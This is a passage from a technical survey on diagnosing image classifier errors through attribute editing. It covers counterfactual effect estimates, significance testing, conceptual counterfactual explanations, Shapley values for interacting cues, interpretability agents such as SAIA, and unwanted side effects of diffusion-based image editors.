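Goyal and colleagues compared the two on images they had built themselves, so that they could change an attribute exactly. One test used their horizontal and vertical bars, with colour as the attribute. In another, networks distinguished bathrooms from showers, and the attribute was an object pasted into the scene. The researchers also estimated the effect with a variational autoencoder, a type of generative model, which either generated matched pairs of new images or made an edited version of an existing one.

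| Test | Share with the attribute in each class | True effect | Comparison without editing | Estimate from new pairs | Estimate from existing images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Rooms | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Rooms | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The comparison without editing overestimated the effect every time. In the first row, the network ignored colour, but 60% of the horizontal bars were red, compared with 40% of the vertical ones. If there were equal numbers of horizontal and vertical bars, 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green bars were horizontal. A network that recognised every bar correctly would therefore answer "horizontal" 20 percentage points more often for red bars, which accounts for nearly all of the 0.21.

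The last column is the relevant one for errors, because an investigator has to start from images the classifier got wrong. Goyal and colleagues suggest averaging over such a set. But when the attribute had a strong effect in these tests, the estimate from existing images was only about half the true value. This may be partly because they compared each original with a generated image, so the difference included whatever the generative model failed to reproduce.

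They also propose two checks that would suit any editing tool. Editing the class itself should have a large effect, and editing a meaningless attribute should have almost none. On coloured digits, changing the digit had an effect of 0.152, out of a possible maximum of about 0.2, and changing a randomly assigned dummy attribute had an effect of 0.003. Failing either check is a clear warning, but passing both does not prove that the other estimates are right.

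As with DiffEx's published score, opposite effects on different images can cancel out in an average. Kawakami and Tian therefore split the average into a positive part and a negative part, each averaged over everyone:

$$\text{average effect}=\text{positive part}-\text{negative part}$$

If a treatment affects nobody, both parts are zero. In a simple model where it helps half the people and harms the other half by the same amount, both are about 0.40.

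Opposite effects have also cancelled out in tests of a real classifier. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020) examined a classifier that labels photographs of celebrities "attractive" or "not attractive". They compared edited faces with unedited reproductions from the same generative model. Their measure of bias is the share of labels that change to "attractive" minus the share that change to "not attractive". The table includes two ordinary image transformations for comparison.

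| Change to the image | Labels changed | Share of changes towards "attractive" | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | 94.2% | 0.164 |
| Black hair | 10.3% | 58.6% | 0.018 |
| Mirror image | 7.3% | 43.6% | −0.009 |
| More brightness | 19.2% | 49.8% | −0.001 |

Brightness changed more labels than anything else in the table, but its bias is almost zero because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. Dash and colleagues were looking for unfair treatment of a group, so it made sense to ignore such changes, but an investigator looking for the causes of errors should examine brightness first. Mirroring the images also changed 7.3% of the labels, even though it removes no attribute.

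An average effect does not explain a particular error, even when all the effects have the same direction. *CEBaB* (2022), a study of text classifiers, calls the effect on a single input the "individual causal concept effect". For the husky, measuring this effect means comparing the classifier's output on the photograph with snow to its output on the same photograph without snow. The average effect of snow on other huskies can make a diagnosis more plausible, but it cannot replace that comparison.

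### Ruling out chance

Image editors start from random noise, so repeating the grass edit would give slightly different scores. For a single photograph, the investigator can make several grass edits and several control edits and check whether the two groups of scores overlap.

With many photographs, one should compare the two edits of each photograph before combining the results. This pairing removes the differences between huskies, which are far larger than those between two versions of the same husky. The sign test is a simple paired test. Suppose that grass lowers the log-odds more than the control does in 16 of 20 misclassified huskies. If the snow made no difference, either edit would be equally likely to have the larger effect, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would be about 0.012, well below the customary limit of 0.05. To apply the same test to repairs,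 one counts the errors that only the grass repaired and those that only the control repaired, and ignores the rest.

Investigators usually test more than one attribute. If 20 attributes have no effect and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 is about 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, here lowering it to 0.0025. The result for snow no longer passes. Passing would take 18 huskies out of 20, since 17 would narrowly miss.

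Bonferroni is strict because it guards against even one false result. A milder aim is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false results among all the attributes that someone declares important. *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs* (2023) defines it as

$$\text{FDR}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|\hat S\cap H_0|}{\max(1,|\hat S|)}\right]$$

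where $\hat S$ is the set of attributes declared important and $H_0$ the set of those that really have no effect. A rate of 0.05 means that about one in 20 of the declared attributes is false on average. For a list of candidates that someone will test further, this is usually good enough.

*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) controls this rate with a betting method. An imaginary gambler starts with a fortune of 1 and bets repeatedly that the classifier's output depends on a concept. If the output does not depend on the concept, the game is fair, and the probability that the fortune ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. When 20 concepts are tested, the threshold is 400 for the first, which matches Bonferroni, 200 for the second and about 133 for the third. Fortunes tend to reach the threshold sooner for concepts with a stronger influence, so the method also ranks the concepts.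 An ordinary p-value doesn't rank them by influence, because a tiny effect can be highly significant if there are enough images.

Their tests don't edit images, however. The simplest one checks whether the output and the amount of a concept vary together, so snow could test as important when darkness was responsible. A stricter version controls for the other concepts, but only those on the list. It might show, for example, that "stick" adds no information about "dog" once the tail and paws are known. The betting scheme would work just as well on pairs of edited images.

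### Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations

Most of the methods so far measure what a classifier relies on and have to be adapted to explain errors. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022) designed a method specifically for errors in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*. Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations (CCE) takes a misclassified image and its correct label, and searches for a few named concepts that would correct the prediction if there were more or less of them. It makes these changes inside the network rather than in the image.

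The method splits the classifier into a lower part, *b*, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and an upper part, *t*, which turns those numbers into class scores. In most of the experiments, the split was just before the last layer of a ResNet18. Each concept is represented by a direction in the space of these numbers. To find the direction for "snow", Abid and colleagues ran 100 images with snow and 100 without it through the lower part, then trained a support vector machine, a simple classifier that separates the two groups with a flat boundary. The concept vector is perpendicular to this boundary, and moving along it should make the numbers more like those of a snowy picture.

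They did this for 170 concepts, including objects, settings such as "street", textures such as "stripes" and image qualities such as "blurriness". They kept the 168 whose boundaries correctly classified at least 70% of held-out test images. The example images don't have to come from the classifier's training data.

For a misclassified image *x* with correct label *y*, CCE then solves

$$\min_{w}\;\mathcal{L}_{CE}\big(y,\;t(b(x)+w\tilde C)\big)+\alpha|w|_1+\beta|w|_2\qquad\text{with}\quad w^{min}\le w\le w^{max}$$

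The rows of $\tilde C$ are the concept vectors, and *w* contains one weight per concept. The first term is small when the upper part gives the correct label a high probability. The other two penalise large weights, and the $|w|_1$ term pushes most of them to zero, which keeps the explanation short. A positive weight means that adding the concept would help the classifier reach the correct label, and a negative weight means that removing it would help. For a zebra that the classifier had labelled "African hunting dog", the explanation was to add stripes and remove polka dots.

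The limits on *w* exclude explanations that make no sense for the image. If the support vector machine detects snow in the picture, CCE can't add any, and if it detects none, CCE can't remove any. There is also a limit on the amount. Let $d_i(x)$ be the image's position relative to the boundary for concept *i*, positive if the concept is present, and $d_i^{max}$ the highest value in the training examples. For a concept that is absent, the upper limit is

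$$w_i^{max}=\frac{d_i^{max}-d_i(x)}{d_i^{max}}$$

One unit of weight moves the image by $d_i^{max}$. If $d_i^{max}$ is 4 and the image is at −1, the weight's limit is 1.25, because that moves the image by 5, exactly to the maximum. The search improves the weights step by step and resets any that exceed their limits. It takes less than 0.3 seconds per image on one processor.

The limits changed the explanation of an error in a test by Abid and colleagues. They trained a classifier on 50 images of dogs with water and 50 of dogs with beds, and it misclassified an image of a dog with water but no bed. Testing each concept separately suggested adding both water and a bed, although the image already had water. With the limits in place, the score for water dropped.

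### How well it finds planted causes

To check the explanations against known causes, Abid and colleagues trained 20 classifiers of five animals, each with a planted dependence. In one, every training photograph of a dog also showed snow. They took 50 misclassified photographs of the same animal without the planted concept and recorded whether CCE ranked that concept among its top three. CCE did so 95% of the time on average, compared with 73% for CoCoX, an earlier method, and 2% for random guessing. On a classifier with no planted dependence, CCE ranked the concept in its top three 4% of the time.

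Combining the concepts in one search added less than these averages suggest. Trying one concept at a time already gave 91%, and nearly all of the improvement from combining them came from the classifier trained on dogs with chairs, where the figure rose from 36% to 98%. For dogs on sand, the combined search did worse than trying one concept at a time, at 76% compared with 90%.

The tests are better evidence that CCE finds what a classifier relies on than that it explains each error. The classifier trained on elephants with buildings correctly classified 82% of elephants photographed with a building and 72% of those photographed without one. If the two sets of photographs were otherwise similar, adding a building would have corrected only about 10 of every 28 errors. Yet CCE ranked "building" among its top three concepts for all 50 errors. It correctly identified the planted dependence, but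 many of these elephants would probably have been misclassified even with a building in the photograph.

CCE found the planted concept in most of the 20 cases even when only about 20% of the training photographs of the animal contained it. A batch version, which finds one set of weights for many errors, also ranked the planted concept highly. This version seems better suited to the evidence because it describes a pattern in the errors rather than explaining each one.

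If the right concept is missing from the library, CCE returns others. Without "bed", the suggestions for images of dogs with beds included "sofa", "bedclothes" and "headboard", which would help most people work out the right concept. Without "snow", the top five suggestions were "mountain", "car", "dog", "minibike" and "headlight", of which only "mountain" is much of a hint.

In one test, Abid and colleagues did change the picture itself, gradually turning photographs of green Granny Smith apples grey. As the colour faded, the classifier's probability for "Granny Smith" fell and CCE's score for "greenness" rose, so CCE correctly identified the known cause of the drop.

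### Tests in medicine

Abid and colleagues also trained a classifier on photographs of 114 skin conditions. For allergic contact dermatitis, the training data contained 259 images of the lightest skin types but only 24 of the darkest. The classifier got 24 test images with dark skin wrong, and for 23 of them CCE ranked "dark skin type" among the three concepts most in need of removal. The shortage of training images makes skin type a plausible cause. But the classifier was right only 20% of the time overall, so it must have made many errors on light skin too, and some of its errors on dark skin probably had the same causes as those. CCE attributed errors on other images to blur, hair on the skin or a photograph taken from too far away, which a dermatologist considered plausible. It sometimes also returned "water" or "ashcan", perhaps because some skin textures resemble them. Abid and colleagues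 leave it to the user to discard such results.

The other medical test used a classifier trained to detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays taken only from the front or back. Abid and colleagues selected 150 misclassified X-rays taken from the side at another hospital, and CCE ranked "lateral view" as the concept most in need of removal for all 150. Where the support vector machine detected a lateral view, the limits on the weights let CCE remove that concept but not add it, though they did not guarantee that it would rank first. Running CCE on lateral X-rays that the classifier got right would have shown whether "lateral view" also ranks first when there is no error to explain.

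### No picture to inspect

CCE changes a list of numbers instead of editing the image, so it avoids visible seams, poor inpainting and editors that fail to draw unusual combinations. But without an edited image, nobody can check by eye that the snow has gone and the dog has stayed the same. If the example images of snow often showed mountains, the vector for "snow" may include mountains too, and a viewer couldn't tell. The new numbers may also not correspond to any possible photograph. For example, "lateral view" is easy to remove from a vector, but a side-on X-ray doesn't contain the information needed to redraw it from the front.

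A person can look at an edited image and see when a change of label is misleading. Oueslati and colleagues, for example, compared their edited faces with those from earlier methods and found theirs less distorted. An edited image can also be tested on any classifier, whereas CCE's weights apply only to the network that produced them.

A method can also name attributes without changing them. Gulshad and Smeulders (2020), in *Explaining with Counter Visual Attributes and Examples*, added faint noise to bird photographs until the classifier chose another species, then used a second model to predict the attributes of the altered image. When the label changed from "cardinal" to "pine grosbeak", the predicted attribute changed from "crested head" to "plain head". But the noise caused both changes, so the result does not show that the crest affected the label.

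CCE does change the concept, though only inside the network, and it is fast enough to run on every error. An investigator can sensibly use it to narrow 168 concepts to three, then edit each of those three in the photograph itself, with a separate control for each edit. If CCE attributes the husky error to snow, the investigator still has to replace the snow and check whether the label changes.

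## Errors that depend on several attributes

When a classifier combines attributes, testing them one at a time may miss the cause of an error or count it twice. Suppose a photograph shows a husky with erect ears standing on snow. An image's score is the log-odds of "wolf" over "husky", so a positive score means the classifier predicts "wolf". The table gives invented scores from two classifiers for this photograph and three edited versions of it.

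| Picture | Classifier A (either attribute is enough) | Classifier B (needs both attributes) |
|---|---|---|
| Snow, erect ears | 2 | 2 |
| Grass, erect ears | 2 | −1 |
| Snow, floppy ears | 2 | −1 |
| Grass, floppy ears | −1 | −1 |

With classifier A, replacing only the snow or lowering only the ears changes nothing, but doing both lowers the score by 3 and corrects the label. Each attribute therefore looks irrelevant when tested alone. With classifier B, either change alone lowers the score by 3, and making both changes also lowers it by 3. Adding the two separate effects gives 6, which is twice the actual fall.

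### Dividing the effect between attributes

Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing out a group's gains among its members, avoid both mistakes. The investigator removes the attributes one after another, in every possible order, and averages the change that each removal causes. For classifier A, whichever attribute goes first has an effect of 0 and the other has an effect of 3. For classifier B, the first has an effect of 3 and the other 0. There are two possible orders, so each attribute averages 1.5 in both cases. In general, attribute *i* gets

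$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

where *N* is the set of all *n* attributes and *v(S)* is the score of the picture that keeps only the attributes in *S*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the attributes in *S* are left after *i* goes.

The values always add up to the effect of removing everything, here 3. But they are the same for both classifiers, although correcting the error takes two edits for A and only one for B. An interaction term tells the two apart:

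$$v(\text{both})-v(\text{snow})-v(\text{ears})+v(\text{neither})$$

It is −3 for A, 3 for B, and 0 when the effects add up. With only two attributes, reporting all four scores is easiest.

Shapley values also depend on which attributes are on the list. Suppose the husky's grey coat is also enough by itself to make classifier A answer "wolf". If the list contains only snow and ears, removing both changes nothing, so each gets a value of 0. Adding the coat to the list gives all three the same positive value, although the classifier and the photograph have not changed.

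### The cost of testing combinations

Each attribute can be present or absent, so *n* attributes give $2^n$ versions of the picture. Ten attributes give 1,024 versions and 20 give more than a million. Versions with many edits are also more likely to contain editing errors.

Testing 20 attributes singly and in pairs takes only 210 edited images. This can show that snow and ears can replace each other, but not that snow, ears and coat can. Another option is to estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orderings of the attributes. A hundred orderings of 20 attributes need at most about 1,900 edited images.

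Explaining a single error may take fewer edited images if the investigator starts by removing all the attributes. If this corrects the label, the investigator restores them one at a time, and removes an attribute again only if restoring it brings the error back. With 20 attributes, this takes 21 edited images. For classifier A, snow and erect ears are both removed again. For classifier B, only the one restored later is. The main drawback is that the first image is so heavily edited that the label may change for other reasons.

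Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, proposes fractional factorial designs, a standard statistical tool that tests a carefully chosen fraction of the attribute combinations, $2^{k-p}$ instead of $2^k$ for *k* attributes. Sarkar's example uses eight images instead of 32 for five attributes and supposedly keeps the effects of single attributes separate from all other effects. With only eight images, however, some single effects are indistinguishable from the interaction of two other attributes, so an interaction between snow and ears could look like an effect of coat colour. A suitable design with 16 images would separate the single and pairwise effects. Sarkar's first two experiments used 5,000 and 400 images for diagnosis, so they do not show how well such small designs work.

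### Redundancy in real classifiers

Painting single attributes grey in RIVAL10 photographs usually had little effect on accuracy. One possible reason is redundancy, meaning that the classifier can rely on the attributes that remain. Painting several parts of an animal grey at once would help to test this. A combined drop in accuracy much larger than the sum of the single drops would suggest redundancy, provided that grey patches of the same total size elsewhere on the animal reduced accuracy less.

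*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) provides more direct evidence about backgrounds and accompanying objects. Each image in its UrbanCars dataset shows a car and a second object pasted onto a background. The classifier must tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as vans. In the training set, 95% of the city cars have a city background and 95% have a city object beside them, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars have country backgrounds and country objects, such as cows, equally often.

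A ResNet-50 with ordinary training was right on 97.6% of images with the same mix of surroundings as in training. Accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower when only the background was of the wrong kind and 11.2 points lower when only the accompanying object was. When both were wrong, accuracy fell by 69.2 points, far more than the 26.5 points the separate drops add up to. The resulting 28.4% is much worse than guessing between the two classes. Apparently, one correct cue could usually make up for a wrong one, but when both were wrong, the network usually followed them instead of the car.

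The Shapley value of the background is the average of its effect with a normal object, 15.3 points, and its effect with a misleading one, 69.2 − 11.2 = 58.0 points. This gives 36.65 points for the background, and the same calculation gives 32.55 for the object. Testing one cue at a time would give only 15.3 points for the background and 11.2 for the object, less than half of their Shapley values.

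### Countering one attribute can expose another

Li, Evtimov and colleagues found that training a network to ignore one spurious attribute often made another do more harm. One of the methods they tested discards training images until each combination of class and attribute is equally common. Their own method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered image and combines the layers' predictions. The table gives the networks' accuracy on images with the usual mix of surroundings and the drop in percentage points when the surroundings are misleading, with negative values for gains.

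| Training | Usual accuracy | Drop, background misleads | Drop, object misleads | Drop, both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Balanced by background | 92.6 | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Balanced by object | 93.1 | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Balanced by both | 71.1 | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Balancing by both cues worked, but it left so few training images that the usual accuracy fell to 71.1%. Last Layer Ensemble avoided this loss but requires the user to know which kinds of attribute to counter.

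The same researchers found a similar pattern in ImageNet, though the evidence is weaker. Many training photographs of the class "carton" have a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to all the test images lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. The average probability it assigned to "carton" rose by only 7.6 percentage points, so much of the drop in accuracy probably had other causes, such as the watermark covering part of the object. The watermark also raised accuracy on cartons by 30 percentage points for a network with ordinary training and by 36 points for one trained to ignore texture, a difference of only three of the 50 carton test images.

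A larger drop in accuracy can occur even when a network relies no more on the remaining attribute. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) attributes this possibility to the loss of accidental support. In its simplified model, the car might add 2 to the score of the right class, while the background adds or subtracts 2 and the object adds or subtracts 3. With a helpful background and a misleading object, the total is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, and the classifier is right. After training that makes it ignore the background, the total is 2 − 3 = −1 and the classifier is wrong, although the object counts for as much as before. When both cues mislead, the same training improves the total from −3 to −1.

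The UrbanCars results fit this explanation. Balancing by either cue increased the drop for the other cue but reduced the drop when both cues conflicted with the car. The increased drops were 36.4 and 60.2 points, still smaller than the original 69.2-point drop when both cues conflicted, so lost support alone could account for them.

Alavi tested the model's predictions on a network that told cats from dogs in pictures with four artificial cues, such as a coloured border. Each cue agreed with the label in 95% of the training images. Alavi then retrained the network on images in which some cues were random. Of the statistically significant changes in accuracy, 97.6% were in the predicted direction. Images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, some with a watermark, gave similar results. Training the network not to rely on the background lowered accuracy on images with a misleading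 watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, but raised accuracy on the worst combination of cues from 66.5% to 93.4%.

Sarkar reports what looks like the same problem in a network that outlines objects in artificial scenes. Training against two spurious factors, one of them background complexity, lowered the F-statistic for background complexity from 89.8 to 9.8 but raised the one for camera angle from 2.2 to 134.5. An F-statistic compares the differences between groups of images with the variation inside each group. The network made far fewer mistakes after training, so the variation inside the groups probably shrank. This could have raised the F-statistic for camera angle even if the angle mattered no more than before.

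These experiments all counter attributes the researchers already knew about. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* warns that removing known attributes can also push a model towards unidentified ones. *MiMu* (2025) proposes a way to counter several attributes at once, but leaves the effects of interactions between them to future research.

### When the label hides the effect

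Redundancy also affects which measure to use. When Alavi trained the cat and dog network with eight cues instead of four, changing one cue rarely changed the label, because the other seven had a larger combined effect. A search for edits that changed labels found nothing in three of five runs, while a search that measured changes in the logits found all eight cues.

This works when each cue adds to the score, as in Alavi's model. It would not work for classifier A in the husky example, because replacing the snow leaves the score itself at exactly 2. The investigator would have to remove the snow and the erect ears together, or test the ears in a picture that no longer has snow. Real classifiers probably fall somewhere between these two cases, so it makes sense to look at the logits first and then test combinations of attributes that seem like plausible causes but have little effect alone.

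### An agent that searches for attributes

The more combinations there are, the more useful it is to automate the search. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) introduced MAIA, a vision-language model that designs and runs its own experiments on other networks. Its successor is SAIA, the agent with which Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues discovered that CLIP recognises teachers by their classrooms. SAIA also checks its own conclusions. Given a classifier and a class, it works as follows:

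1. The agent looks at the ImageNet images with the highest scores for the class and lists attributes that might explain the scores.
2. It writes short programs that generate new images or edit existing ones, run the classifier on them and display the scores.
3. It revises its list and runs more experiments until it reaches a conclusion.
4. A separate language model describes ten images that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten that should score low. An image generator draws them, and the classifier scores them.
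5. If the two groups' average scores are too close, the agent looks at the images that do not fit its conclusion and starts again. It stops after at most ten rounds.

Most runs took two to four rounds. A full ten rounds cost about $3, with each round taking 10 to 20 minutes.

In one example, SAIA investigated a classifier of suits and first concluded that it preferred corporate settings. But in the generated images, a few office scenes scored low and a few other scenes scored high. SAIA then compared men with women and found that gender was the real cause. In the final check, the example images of men in suits scored between 0.65 and 0.75, and those of women scored between 0.17 and 0.27.

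The cause was known because the SAIA team had planted it. They built 130 classifiers, each from an object detector and a second model that checks for an attribute. If the object is present but the attribute is missing, the classifier's score is

$$(1-\alpha)\times\text{detector score}$$

With α at 0.9, a detector score of 0.8 falls to 0.08, and with α at 0.5 it falls to 0.4. The 18 kinds of planted dependence cover five colours, two materials, six settings, the object's state (such as an open umbrella), and the gender or age group of the person with the object. For 30 of the classifiers, the researchers reversed the usual associations, for example by making an apron classifier give higher scores when the person with the apron is a man.

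They compared SAIA with three alternatives: a method that described the highest-scoring images without running experiments, a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model, and the best of ten runs of that agent. To grade a description, they generated 20 images from it and counted how often the description correctly predicted a high or low score. SAIA did better than all three at both strengths of dependence. Its results improved over the rounds and approached those of a correct description written by the researchers.

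This measure somewhat favours SAIA, because the agent uses a very similar test to decide whether to continue. SAIA's advantage was smaller in a more independent comparison, in which GPT-4 was given the correct description and picked the closer of two answers. For the strong dependences, it picked SAIA's answer in 59% to 62% of cases, where 50% would mean no difference.

### Finding two attributes at once

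Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues built ten more classifiers with two planted attributes each. Five, like classifier B, gave a high score only if both attributes were present, and the other five, like classifier A, needed only one of them. One pair of classifiers, for example, recognised benches by wood and a beach setting. The table gives the number of classifiers for which each agent found neither attribute, one or both.

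| Classifier needs | Agent | Neither | One | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attributes | SAIA | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Both attributes | MAIA | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Either attribute | SAIA | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Either attribute | MAIA | 3 | 2 | 0 |

SAIA found both attributes in 80% of cases when the classifier needed both, but in only 20% when either was enough. These percentages are rough because each group had only five classifiers, but the difference is what one would expect from the husky example. If a classifier needs both attributes, removing either one lowers the score, but if either is enough, a wooden bench still scores high away from the beach, and so does a metal bench on the beach.

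The researchers suggest that SAIA stops once it has found one attribute. This can explain only one of its four failures with these classifiers, because in the other three it found neither attribute. For the benches, it concluded that the classifier preferred "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings", presumably because such benches are often wooden. The researchers propose a tree-like search to force the agent to look for more attributes. In a simple version, each time the agent found an attribute, it would remove that attribute from all the test images and search again.

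### The agent's own biases

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues caution that the language model's prior assumptions limit which attributes it proposes and may bias it toward evidence that fits those assumptions. They think this is probably why SAIA did worse on the classifiers with reversed associations.

The image generator is also biased, and almost always drew a man when prompted for a person wearing a tie. The researchers tested the effect of such biases by controlling how often the generator drew men while SAIA investigated a classifier that responded more strongly to ties on men. SAIA found the classifier's dependence on gender every time, but needed more rounds when the generator drew more men than women. In another test, the researchers replaced half of the agent's image descriptions with blank text, and the agent detected the problem in 80% of trials.

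SAIA's findings about CLIP and YOLOv8 came from generated images, so the researchers also checked them on real photographs. YOLOv8's average score for pedestrians was 0.49 on photographs that fitted SAIA's description and 0.07 on those that did not. CLIP's average scores for teachers were much closer, at 0.25 and 0.23, compared with 0.22 and 0.17 on generated images. The two groups of photographs also differed in other ways, so this check shows a correlation rather than the effect of an edit.

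SAIA measures a classifier's reliance on visual attributes. To explain why the classifier labeled a particular husky a "wolf", one could give SAIA's agent only that photograph to edit and score each edit by the log-odds of "wolf" over "husky".

### Work since SAIA

Agents of this kind are still in use. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a version of MAIA to name visual concepts inside a network. But running more experiments does not always lead to better explanations. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent that explains the parts of language models and compared it with a language model that received a fixed set of results and answered in one pass. The two did about equally well on six tasks. The agent's language model also seemed to have memorised some published answers, which inflated its results. Memorisation is less likely with SAIA's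 130 specially built classifiers, but an agent could still guess a stereotyped dependence.

SAIA also tries many hypotheses on small numbers of images, so some may seem right by chance. *EvalRx* (2026) describes an agent that tests each hypothesis about a model's failures, corrects for the number of tests and can return an inconclusive result. The agent works on language, vision-language and audio-language models. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) searches without an agent, using StyleGAN to edit images. It found that a Vision Transformer and a ResNet with similar accuracy relied on different irrelevant features.

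Alavi's MD-PEEL is closer to attribute ablation than SAIA is, because it starts from a classifier's errors. It compares images that the classifier misclassified or barely got right with the training images that it classified correctly and most confidently. A vision-language model captions both groups, and a language model turns the differences into hypotheses about the context, such as "lush, tropical background". MD-PEEL then edits images to test each hypothesis and measures the change in the logits. It can also retrain the classifier to ignore what it has found and repeat the search. In one run on the bird photographs, it found the watermark only in the second round, after retraining the classifier to ignore the background.

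Alavi first compared each edit with minor changes such as cropping, and MD-PEEL wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebo hypotheses, which involved the same kind of edit without changing the attribute in question. When the control was instead an edit of the same kind, such as a different background of the same type, MD-PEEL confirmed none. The image editor was a bigger problem than the choice of control. Even among the edits that passed an automatic check, only 14% to 43% changed the background from one type to the other.

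## Edits that change more than the named attribute

Suppose an editor replaces the snow behind a husky with grass and also makes the dog's ears droop. If the label changes, the investigator cannot tell whether the snow or the ears caused the error. If the editor instead leaves half the snow in place and the label stays the same, the snow may still be the cause. Both kinds of fault are common, and some are hard to see in the edited image.

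### Attributes that change together

Generative models learn from photographs which attributes often occur together, so editing one can change others. In *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model to change smiles and glasses in photographs of celebrities. In early tests, changing the smile sometimes also removed the person's hair or glasses, and they attributed this to correlations in the training photographs. To reduce the problem, they gave the model four more labels (male, bald, wearing lipstick and wearing a hat) and kept these at their original values during the edit. This method works only for labelled attributes.

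They also found a trade-off between making the requested edit and preserving the rest of the face. One version of their model starts from the noise that reproduces the photograph. Another also receives a fixed summary of the face, computed by a second network. With the same settings, the first version scored 99.1 out of 100 for producing the intended smile or its absence, and the second scored 94.9. But the second changed the face about half as much, with a perceptual distance from the unedited reproduction of 0.066, compared with 0.139 for the first. An investigator who chooses an editor by how reliably it makes the requested change may therefore get one that also changes much of the rest of the face.

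A second cause of unwanted changes is classifier-free guidance, which Penzel and Denzler use to strengthen an edit. It multiplies the influence of the conditions given to the diffusion model. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, point out that these conditions usually include every labelled attribute. If the edit is meant to make an older woman smile, the conditions might be "smiling, female, not young". Only the first has changed, but a guidance scale of 3 triples the influence of all three, so the edit may also make her face look older. Xia and colleagues call this attribute amplification.

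In one example, adding a smile with strong guidance also made the person look older, added glasses and altered the person's identity. Glasses were not a labelled attribute, so guidance cannot have strengthened a glasses label. The model may have learned to associate glasses with older people, in which case both causes contributed. In breast X-rays, changing tissue density made circular skin markers more visible. A cancer classifier that reacted to the markers would then seem to rely on breast density.

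Their remedy splits the attributes into those that the edit should affect and those that should stay the same, and gives each group its own scale:

$$\epsilon_\varnothing+\omega_{aff}\,(\epsilon_{aff}-\epsilon_\varnothing)+\omega_{inv}\,(\epsilon_{inv}-\epsilon_\varnothing)$$

Here $\epsilon_\varnothing$ is the noise the model predicts without conditions, and $\epsilon_{aff}$ and $\epsilon_{inv}$ are its predictions from each group alone. Raising $\omega_{aff}$ strengthens the smile but not age or sex.

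To measure side effects, Xia and colleagues ran a separate detector for each attribute and recorded how much its accuracy score changed as guidance increased. If a detector of sex becomes more accurate after an edit to the smile, the edit has exaggerated the signs of sex. With Rasal and colleagues' method, strong guidance raised the score for smiling by 12.9 points and the score for sex by 3.0. Factored guidance raised the score for smiling by 13.1 points and lowered the score for sex by 1.5. In chest X-rays edited to change the patient's sex, ordinary guidance raised the scores for other attributes by 10.7 points, and factored guidance raised them by 0.6.

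Factored guidance requires a model trained on a labelled list of attributes, and someone must decide which of them should stay the same. Most editors that take only a written instruction therefore can't use it. With those editors, a sensible precaution is to use the weakest edit that visibly changes the attribute.

### Failed edits and rebuilt scenes

*RePair* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) edited the wrong results of an image search so that they matched the query. For the query "playing chess alone", for example, it edited a picture of several players to show only one. People checked 800 edits and found that 60 fell short: 34 did not fully match the query, 21 had rebuilt the scene instead of changing one detail, and five had minor or debatable faults.

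However, half of the 800 edits were to captions, which are much easier to edit than images. Of the 400 edited images, 42 (10.5%) were flawed. The requested change was wrong or incomplete in 20, the editor rebuilt the scene in 21, and one had a visible artefact. The rate is probably higher for unselected edits, because the editor made three versions of each image and software kept the one most similar to the original. This selection helps exclude rebuilt scenes, but it may also favour versions in which too little has changed.

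An edit can fail because the instruction was bad or because the editor could not follow it. Agarwal, Gangrade and colleagues (2026), in *LEDGE*, separated these two causes. They asked an editor, VAREdit, to correct images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 had drawn incorrectly, such as one with two handbags instead of four. When a vision-language model wrote the instructions, the editor repaired 226 of 1,324 images. With correct instructions, compiled from the benchmark's own records, it repaired 512, but 61% of the images were still wrong. For images from the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 68% were still wrong with correct instructions.

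Of the unrepaired images from the older model, 56.3% still lacked an object the editor should have added, and 9.5% violated a requirement they had met before the edit. Some of the repairs were probably due to chance. In a sample of 600 images, redrawing the picture from new random noise corrected 16% of the errors, while editing with correct instructions corrected 37%.

Counting and placing objects is harder than most ablations, so these rates do not carry over directly. But the many missing objects show a risk for tests of sufficiency. If the editor fails to add snow to an image, snow will look harmless, just as beards did when C-VCE failed to draw them.

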